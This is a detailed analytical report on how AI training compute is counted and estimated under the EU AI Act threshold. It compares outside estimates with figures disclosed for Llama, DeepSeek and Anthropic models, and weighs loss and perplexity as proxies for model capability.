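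Even so, the range is far narrower than an outsider can usually give. Its top is less than twice its bottom, compared with nine times for Epoch AI's best grade. But the Commission, unlike Epoch AI, does not say how sure anyone must be that the true total is within the range. It expects providers to document their assumptions, their method and the remaining uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation that the AI Office can request must also include the computational resources and energy that the model used. The energy figure is helpful because it comes from different meters.

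The Commission says it allows the margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete. That justifies tolerating an uncertain utilisation figure, but it does not seem to justify leaving out computation that the provider knows about and could count.

### Estimating before the run starts

A provider has to make its first estimate of training compute before there is anything to measure. According to the AI Act's recitals, developers plan training carefully and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know whether a model will cross the limit. The Commission concludes that they should estimate the cumulative total before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate reaches the limit, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use during training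 and for the rest of the model's life.

The notification gives the amount to two significant figures and describes the method. The Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With the 30% margin, the actual amount could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the second significant figure suggests more precision than the estimate needs to have.

Post-training is probably the weakest part of an early estimate, because developers may not decide how much to do until they have seen the pre-trained model. A developer that plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^23 for post-training is below the threshold, but tripling the post-training would put the model above it. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will exceed the threshold. They proposed a first notification when the developer commits its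 computing resources, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. The regulator could then replace the forecast with a measurement as soon as one existed.

The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no revised version in spring 2026. Around the same time, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold itself, and that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when practical experience makes it necessary, and it warns that the list of exclusions may change. The guidelines do not bind providers, but according to the Commission's *Guidelines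 for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they will guide enforcement, which could begin on 2 August 2026.

### Counting everything the developer spent

The Commission counts the computation that made the model capable. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) expect developers to exploit any measure narrower than everything they spent, so the first of their seven principles is to count all of a project's computation and technical costs. This includes multiplications by zero, which a model's design may make redundant but which the chips still carry out. It also includes preparing the dataset, training a teacher model for distillation, and branches of development that the developer tried and dropped.

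Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved the model by distillation from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, but the $6 million excluded the cost of training R1. They argue that accounting rules with the same gap would encourage developers to move as much work as possible into the exempt part of a project.

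Two of the principles exclude some compute from the count. Developers may leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they get free from others, partly because nobody can trace it reliably and partly because everyone else has the same resources. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Developers may also leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data or training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage such work. Under the Commission's rules, however, training a model to refuse requests does count, because it updates the parameters.

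Casper and colleagues would also allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. For example, a developer that pays to use another company's closed model cannot know how much computation each answer took, but it can estimate this from the price. The developer would have to write an itemised report that an auditor could check, justifying each estimate and exemption. They would set separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other, for instance by replacing data from human experts, which is expensive but takes no computation, with cheaper machine-generated data that takes a lot. Their final principle is that regulators should update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

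The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, had recommended a much narrower count that leaves out recomputation and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues call these exclusions loopholes. The Commission also leaves out recomputation, and its exclusion of exploratory research would cover many discarded branches.

There is a good case for the narrower view, which excludes failed runs. A developer that abandons three runs before succeeding uses more compute than a rival that gets the same model right the first time, but its model is no more capable. If regulators want compute as a guide to capability, counting the failed runs makes it less accurate. The effect could be large, since on Cottier and colleagues' assumptions a project's experiments can use more compute than its final run. But a developer has to label each run as a failure or as part of the model's development,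 and it has an incentive to label many as failures. Casper and colleagues admit that any rule will leave grey areas, which is why they put so much weight on the itemised report.

### Hard cases

For doubtful cases, Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation toward training compute if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

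AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10^11 FLOP. A count of parameter updates alone would miss more than 99% of this compute. The search counts as training compute because the positions it produced suited the program at that stage of training and would have been much less useful for training another program. Reinforcement learning on language models is similar when the model writes its own practice answers.

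Auxiliary models are harder to classify. The study's example is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, answered a set of prompts. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired good ones with bad ones. The earlier version then calculated how likely it was to give each answer, and training used those probabilities to adjust the new version. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation behind the answers and grades, because other developers could use that data for other models, but would count the computation behind the probabilities, because these are specific to one model. The Commission's rule depends on whether the data is public, so the computation that produced the answers counts if the developer keeps them private.

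The three approaches differ most clearly on distillation. If a teacher supplies probabilities for each possible next word while the new model trains, Erben and colleagues count the teacher's computation. If the teacher writes ordinary text that any model could learn from, they exclude it under their second question. The Commission counts the computation used to write private text but not the computation used to train the teacher, although that training contributed to what the new model can do. Casper and colleagues count both the writing and the teacher's training.

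Merging models can raise the compute total without a matching gain in capability. Suppose a developer separately trains two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their weights. Under the Commission's rule, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit, even though both originals were under it and the merged model is far less than twice as capable as either. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches of training is standard practice at some companies, and they worry that strict counting could discourage a useful technique.

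They also suggested that providers could leave out minor operations that together take less than 20% of the total. This threshold is slightly above the typical disagreement between the two methods after averaging, so a smaller omission would be hard to detect anyway. But omissions bias the reported total downward. Leaving out 20% makes the true total 25% higher than the reported one, before any other error. The Commission's guidelines contain no such exemption.

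### One project, several totals

The invented run from the beginning of this section can show how much these choices matter. After pre-training, the developer uses reinforcement learning. The model generates 3 trillion tokens, using 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and trains on half of them, using another 6 FLOP per parameter for each. The pre-training data included 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text, which the developer kept as the best fifth of 5 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 300 billion parameters. The developer had trained this teacher in-house on 5 trillion tokens.

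| Accounting boundary | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Increase over final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | – |
| Plus post-training | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Plus writing the synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 75% |
| Plus training the teacher | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.95 × 10^25 | 225% |

Most published estimates would count only the first line. Applying the two questions from Erben and colleagues gives 7.5 × 10^24, since other models could learn from the teacher's text. The Commission's rules give 1.05 × 10^25, just over the limit. Leaving out the discarded samples and counting only the synthetic text that the provider kept would put the total under the limit, at 8.1 × 10^24. Publishing the synthetic data would also bring the Commission's total under the limit, to 7.5 × 10^24, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues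 would count at least 1.95 × 10^25, or 1.05 × 10^25 if the teacher had been someone else's open model.

Suppose a research group counts the teacher model's compute and a developer counts only through the end of post-training. Their totals would therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 even if neither made a mistake, and better logs would not reduce the difference.

Suppose the developer measures its final run to within 2% and reports 6.0 × 10^24. The total that the Commission wants is 1.05 × 10^25, which is 75% higher and far outside the 30% margin. Adding post-training raises the reported figure to 7.5 × 10^24, but the total is still 40% higher. An outsider who counted the right things but overestimated them by 40% would arrive at 1.5 × 10^25. That estimate is poor, but it is proportionally closer to the total than the developer's measurement of the final run, and it puts the model on the correct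 side of the limit.

A regulator would need the four lines of the table separately to apply its own boundary, or to apply a new one if the rules changed. Even a carefully measured single total would not be enough.

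## How outside estimates compare with disclosed figures

Leading developers rarely publish their total training compute, so outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates were. Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic have each disclosed enough for a partial check, though the level of detail varies widely.

### Llama 3.1

Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The 6ND formula gives

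6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.79 × 10^25

After rounding, the two figures are identical. Meta may well have used the same formula, though, so the match may not independently confirm the estimate. A fuller count would include attention, which adds about 4% given Llama's 126 layers, width of 16,384 and contexts of 8,192 tokens. That brings the total to roughly 3.95 × 10^25, which no longer rounds to Meta's figure.

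Meta also calls 3.8 × 10^25 its training budget, so the number may have been planned rather than counted afterwards. Neither explanation fits very well with Meta's calculation that the best use of that budget would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, because 6ND gives 4.0 × 10^25 for that run.

If both totals were calculated with the same formula, their agreement doesn't show that the inputs are correct. Anyone can count the parameters because Meta released the model, but the number of training tokens is known only from Meta's own statement. If the true number were 20 trillion, the total calculated from the published inputs would still match the published total, and both would be 22% below the actual figure.

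Chip-hours offer a more independent check. Meta's model card, in the copy that Microsoft hosts, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the 405B model. Dividing 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP by that many chip-hours, converted to seconds, gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, about 34% of the H100's peak.

Meta's paper reports a utilisation of 38–43% for the stages of pre-training. The difference isn't suspicious, because those percentages measure utilisation while the cluster was running, whereas the chip-hours probably include time lost to failures. Faulty GPUs alone interrupted the run 148 times. The hours may also include some post-training.

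Even this check is fairly loose. If Meta had really used 20 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would be 44%, which is also believable. The reported utilisation doesn't help much, because engineers calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by a formula for the operations per token, so a mistake in the formula would affect both figures. Meta evidently calculated its carbon emissions from the chip-hours, so they aren't independent evidence. They come to about 290 tonnes per million chip-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

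The smaller Llama models are a harder test for outside estimates. The table uses a figure of 15 trillion training tokens for the 8B and 70B models, in line with Meta's rounded figure. It also shows the training compute an outsider would have estimated from the chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Llama 3.1 model | 6ND (FLOP) | H100-hours | Implied utilisation | Estimate at 40% (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ 6ND |
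|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.46 million | 14% | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.9 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 25% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 34% | 4.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimate is only 17% too high for the 405B model but almost three times too high for the 8B model, even though the outsider knew the exact chip-hours and chip type. Meta may have run the small models less efficiently, or its chip-hours may cover more than pre-training. Either way, the usual assumption of 30–50% utilisation fails for two of the three models. The estimate would put the 70B model right at the European limit of 10^25 FLOP, while 6ND puts it more than a third below.

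### When the inputs are public and the totals still differ

Researchers can get different compute totals from the same parameter and token counts. The paper *UberWeb* (2026) lists 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is six times the parameters times the tokens (6ND). *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23, or 31% more, for a Llama model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Attention could explain most of the difference, since adding it to 6ND gives 9.1 × 10^23 if each token in an 8,192-token context is compared with all the others, not just earlier ones.

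The gap is much wider for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the 14-billion-parameter version, *Scaling with Collapse* lists 8.58 × 10^24 FLOP, while 6ND gives 1.5 × 10^24. The excess is about the compute that attention would need if every training token had come in a context of 131,072 tokens. Developers don't normally train that way. Meta, for example, used 8,192-token contexts for Llama's main pre-training stage and lengthened them later. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the paper lists 1.29 × 10^25, which is above the European limit, while 6ND gives 3.5 × 10^24. A reader who relied on the listed total would think Alibaba had a legal obligation it probably didn't have.

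The same paper uses Google's Gemma 3 12B to illustrate the accounting problem that distillation creates. It puts the model's own training at 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a teacher's forward passes raises the total to 2.46 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24.

### DeepSeek-V3

In its technical report, DeepSeek calculates the widely quoted $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the context took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

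DeepSeek states that the cost covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, an omission that Casper and colleagues criticised. DeepSeek owned the cluster and valued the hours at the rental price, so the figure isn't a record of money spent. An outsider could recover the exact chip-hours by dividing the $5.576 million by $2, but only because DeepSeek had multiplied the hours by $2 to get the cost.

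The chip-hours are more informative than the dollars. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the pre-training chip-hours give 3.8 × 10^24, about 17% too high. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is twice as high. An analyst who knew this and still assumed 40% would get 7.7 × 10^24, or 2.3 times the 6ND figure. Knowing more about the run makes this estimate worse because the 40% utilisation figure is a rule of thumb from 16-bit training.

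Readers who took the $5.576 million as the cost of catching up with the leading laboratories made a different mistake. The figure is reasonable for one successful training run, but it is almost no guide to what DeepSeek spent learning how to do it.

### Anthropic's upper limit

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pre-training loss curves in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use that measure to limit AI development. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made the same claim on social media. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports his clarification that the figure includes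 post-training.

Some outside estimates were much higher. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If those models are among the ones Anthropic meant, his estimate was at least three times too high.

Nesov's revision shows where such an error can come from. He had partly worked backwards from the economics of serving the models to customers, assuming that the chips ran at 60–70% utilisation. That pointed to about 650 billion active parameters. He also assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter. When an analyst sets the number of tokens as a multiple r of the parameters, the 6ND formula becomes

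C ≈ 6rN²

so any error in N counts twice. With Nesov's original inputs, this gives 3.0 × 10^26. After Anthropic's statement, he lowered the parameters to about 450 billion and the ratio to 60, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. Changing the parameters halves the total, and changing the ratio halves it again.

Nesov adjusted the new estimate to fit Anthropic's statement, so their agreement doesn't confirm the estimate. The agreement also depends on his reading of which models the statement covers. He thinks most of the Opus 4 models are below 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for such exceptions, but the statement doesn't identify them.

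Not every outsider had overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Epoch AI's range for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended at 1.0 × 10^26, which is at least consistent with the scale Anthropic described. This comparison doesn't test the estimate, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025.

Anthropic gave no total for any model, so analysts can't calculate how far off any one estimate was. The reported clarification about post-training answers one question about which compute Anthropic counted, but several remain. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made some releases by continuing to train earlier models, and that one of these releases may have learned from the larger Mythos 5. The Commission's rules would count the compute used to train the earlier models and the compute used to generate non-public training text with Mythos. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted either. No outside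 party has announced a check of the logs. Anthropic also had an interest in how people read the figure, because it released it while arguing about which measure governments and companies should use to limit AI.

The statement is still useful because Anthropic knows its own training runs, and a false claim about most of a year's models would be risky when so many employees could contradict it. An analyst who estimates 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a typical Claude model should lower that estimate. But the statement doesn't show whether a model exceeds the European threshold, because a model under 10^26 FLOP could still use nine times that threshold.

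### Model totals and company totals

Even if an analyst had an accurate training compute total for every model a company had released, the sum would be a poor estimate of the company's research compute, because most of that compute may go to other work.

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI drew on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The reports put training compute at $3 billion, compute for running models (inference) at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion and total research and development at $5 billion. A three-year spread would make the total $6 billion.

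For comparison, Epoch AI took the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. The GPT-4.5 cost range given earlier has a midpoint of about $390 million. The other models were much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $14 million to $69 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

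The final training runs cost about $450 million, or 9% of the $5 billion, if every model is at the middle of its range, and about $1.3 billion, or about a quarter, if every model is at the top. An analyst who added up the known models would therefore understate OpenAI's research and development compute by a factor of 4 to 11.

These numbers are rough because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year, and because Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separated training from research. But the spending figures or the estimates for the final runs would have to be wrong by a very large factor to close the gap.

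The rest of the money went to experiments, failed runs and models that were never released. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but kept it in-house, using it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, a total that counts only released models leaves out what was probably one of Anthropic's larger runs of that period.

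The opposite mistake is to assign a company's total to one model. The $3 billion that OpenAI labelled "training" would buy about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP at the same prices and utilisation, eight times the midpoint of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. A company's stock of chips is misleading in the same way. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thinks a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, leaving too few for experiments and serving customers.

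### How to test the estimates properly

The individual cases can't show how accurate outside estimates are in general. That would require systematically comparing many estimates with disclosed totals. Epoch AI did something like this, but only to test its method of inferring compute from test scores.

Research on capability provides a good model for a broader test. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own standardised runs. Most of the reported scores were close to Epoch AI's, so systematic exaggeration seems to be rare. Epoch AI could make this comparison because it could run the models again. Nobody can repeat a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars just to measure its compute, so a test of compute estimates has to rely on what developers disclose.

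Such a test could start with a few dozen models whose developers have published a total and enough detail to work out what it includes. The organiser should hide more than the total, because anyone with the parameter and token counts can estimate it with 6ND. Each case should have several versions with different evidence. One might contain only the chip-hours, another only press reports about the cluster, and a third only test scores. Each analyst would submit an estimate and a 90% interval before seeing the answer.

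For each model, the organiser then calculates

e = log₁₀(estimate ÷ disclosed total)

The error, e, is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the disclosed figure, so an estimate twice the disclosed figure has an error of +0.30 and one half of it has an error of −0.30. In percentages, these errors would be +100% and −50%, and their average would wrongly suggest that the analysts tend to guess high. The median of e measures bias, and the median of its absolute value measures the typical size of the error.

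The three Llama estimates from chip-hours have errors of +0.47, +0.20 and +0.07. The median is +0.20, a factor of 1.6. All three errors are positive, so the bias is as large as the typical error. But the three models come from one company and used one type of chip, and the estimates assume the same utilisation, so they are close to a single observation. A disclosure like Anthropic's is harder to use because it gives only a limit. If it covers the Opus 4 models, the analysis would have to treat +0.48 as the minimum for Nesov's error.

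The test should also check whether analysts' 90% intervals are well calibrated. If they are, and the errors are independent, about 18 of 20 intervals should contain the disclosed total. Six or more misses would then happen only about 1% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

Two problems would remain. Analysts who follow the field may remember that Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the best cases are new models, with estimates recorded before the developer publishes anything. A disclosed total may also include different computation from the estimate, and the organiser has to correct for this before comparing them.

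### Who discloses, and why

Even a well-run test would cover only models whose developers disclose their compute, and those models may differ from others in ways that affect the result.

Llama 3.1 is an unusually easy case. Meta wanted stable training, so it chose a standard dense design and a fairly simple post-training procedure. The formula suits such a model very well. A closed model may be a mixture of experts trained with long reinforcement learning and an undisclosed teacher model. Analysts who did well on Llama could do badly on that model, even with equal care.

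Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that the trends in Epoch AI's comparison leave out many of the best-performing models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. Other models are included on thin evidence. GLM-4's Chinese developer had stated only that it used ten trillion training tokens, so Epoch AI borrowed a speculative guess of 200 billion parameters and calculated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 150 billion parameters, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25.

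Whether developers disclose a figure may also depend on what it is. They have more reason to correct outside estimates that make them look wasteful, or put them above a legal limit, than estimates that are too low. Suppose analysts overestimate 20 models by a factor of 2 and underestimate another 20 by the same factor, so that they have no overall bias. If developers correct half of the overestimates but only a tenth of the underestimates, the public will see ten corrections downward and two upward, and the analysts will appear to overestimate by a factor of 2. Anthropic's statement and DeepSeek's cost were both surprisingly low and attracted a lot of attention, so this effect could explain some of the impression that outsiders overestimate compute.

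Testing analysts on open models, while showing them only what they would know about a closed model, reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. The test accounts for missing information, but not for differences in training methods between open and closed developers, such as those that may exist between Meta and OpenAI. Accounting for those differences would require true totals for a sample of closed models, chosen regardless of whether their developers wanted to publish the totals.

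## Inferring capability from compute, loss and public scores

An outsider can't determine what a model can do from its training compute alone, even if the total is exact. Loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, and test scores are more closely related to capability, but they become available later. A developer can forecast training compute before a run begins and can measure loss once pre-training ends. Test scores require a finished model, and the public usually gets them only after a release.

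### Why compute predicts loss better than skill

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that it follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. A common explanation is that text contains many patterns, a few very frequent and most rare. A model trained with little compute learns the frequent ones, such as basic grammar, and with more compute it learns progressively rarer ones. No single pattern has much effect on the average loss, so the curve is smooth.

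Performance on a task can change much more abruptly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes the task 12% of the time. At 97% per step it finishes 54% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The model has improved steadily, but a test that scores only finished tasks would show a sudden jump.

The link between training compute and capability also changes over time, because algorithms improve and post-training can raise capability while using little compute. Reasoning models complicate the link further, because they write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more compute each time they are used. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^14 FLOP to write 500 tokens and 2 × 10^15 to write 10,000. The longer answer may be much better, but none of that computation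 counts as training compute.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on the capability scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds from test scores. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The paper finds that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the gap is about a year of progress.

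### How fast a compute threshold drifts

To measure algorithmic progress, Epoch AI combines the capability trend with data on training compute and estimates how much of the improvement came from each source. A simple model of this kind would be

capability = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + g · years

where b is the gain from ten times the compute and g is the yearly gain from better methods. A year of better methods is then worth a factor of 10^(g/b) in compute.

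Compute and time rise together at the frontier, which makes it hard to separate gains from compute and gains from better methods. Suppose that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capability by 0.6 units. This fits a model in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.53 units and better methods add 0.25 units a year, equivalent to a threefold increase in compute. It fits equally well if the figures are 0.42 and 0.33, but then a year of better methods is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. Telling these apart requires reliable compute figures for models away from the frontier, such as small recent ones. Ho and colleagues describe their estimate of algorithmic progress as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

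The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in the starting year.

| Years later | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The required compute falls tenfold in about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. After three years at the faster rate, it is below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but it would have to know the rate. After three years, the thresholds based on the two rates would differ by a factor of eight.

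Compute can still help rank models that developers trained at about the same time with similar methods. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, the first author of the 2020 paper, puts less weight on the compute used in a single training run. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

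Vladimir Nesov's reply in the thread that backslashN started is more cautious. He guesses that the methods that arrived in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Both views are forecasts, and Nesov had just cut another of his compute estimates by a factor of four, so neither is reliable enough to set a threshold.

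### Perplexity

Loss is a closer proxy for capability than compute is, because it reflects improvements in pre-training methods. If a laboratory finds a way for a model to learn more from the same compute, the model's loss falls but its compute total doesn't change.

For a test text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is exp(L), as *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* sets out, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

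On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He asked developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. To start the process, he published OpenAI's losses on a held-out sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761 and an unreleased model's was 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

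Pachocki argues that abilities emerge as loss falls. He says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But he doesn't know what they will be, and he concedes that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. A regulator may therefore be able to infer from loss that a model is stronger than its predecessor, but not whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

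The timing is also hard to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research nonprofit METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate and in almost a year and a half at the slower rate.

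Which rate applies depends on what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released the accumulated gains all at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term investment in research and compute, and automation to a smaller extent. If that is right, some of the recent speed came from catching up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake.

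### Comparing losses between developers

Microsoft soon published a figure for its MAI-2 Base model. The blog thezvi reports that Microsoft ran the model on OpenAI's test text, with permission, and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Outsiders can compare the two figures directly because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

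Per-token losses are directly comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that two equally capable models can get very different losses if they split text differently. Suppose one model divides 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token. Another divides the same text into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predicted the text equally well, but their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7.

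Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte to get around this:

bits per byte = L × tokens ÷ (bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example score 0.29. This score corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text. A model trained on data that resembles OpenAI's code will do better on that code than one trained mostly on books. Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

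The tokenizer could distort comparisons even within OpenAI's series. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokens hold 5% more text on average, the reported fall from 0.91 to 0.904 understates the improvement, which would be about 5% per byte. That change wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

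Another objection is that the test text is small, which OpenAI admits, according to thezvi. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Random error seems unlikely to explain the shape. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, 10,000 independent tokens would give an average with a standard error of about 0.015. Tokens in a computer program aren't independent, so the same precision would require a larger sample. But GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.143 below GPT-4o's, and since both models were tested on the same text, much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Bias is a more serious worry, because a larger sample of the same company's code would have the same peculiarities.

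Anthropic published a loss curve in reply to OpenAI, showing that Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and that the company's best internal model had reached 0.225 by November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two developers' curves are comparable, even though Anthropic's numbers look far better, because each developer uses its own data and units. thezvi thinks that is enough to begin with, because the path of loss within one family of models matters most at first.

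### What loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues against basing a limit on it alone, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The table lists the published losses, which are comparable only within one company, alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

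| Company | Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
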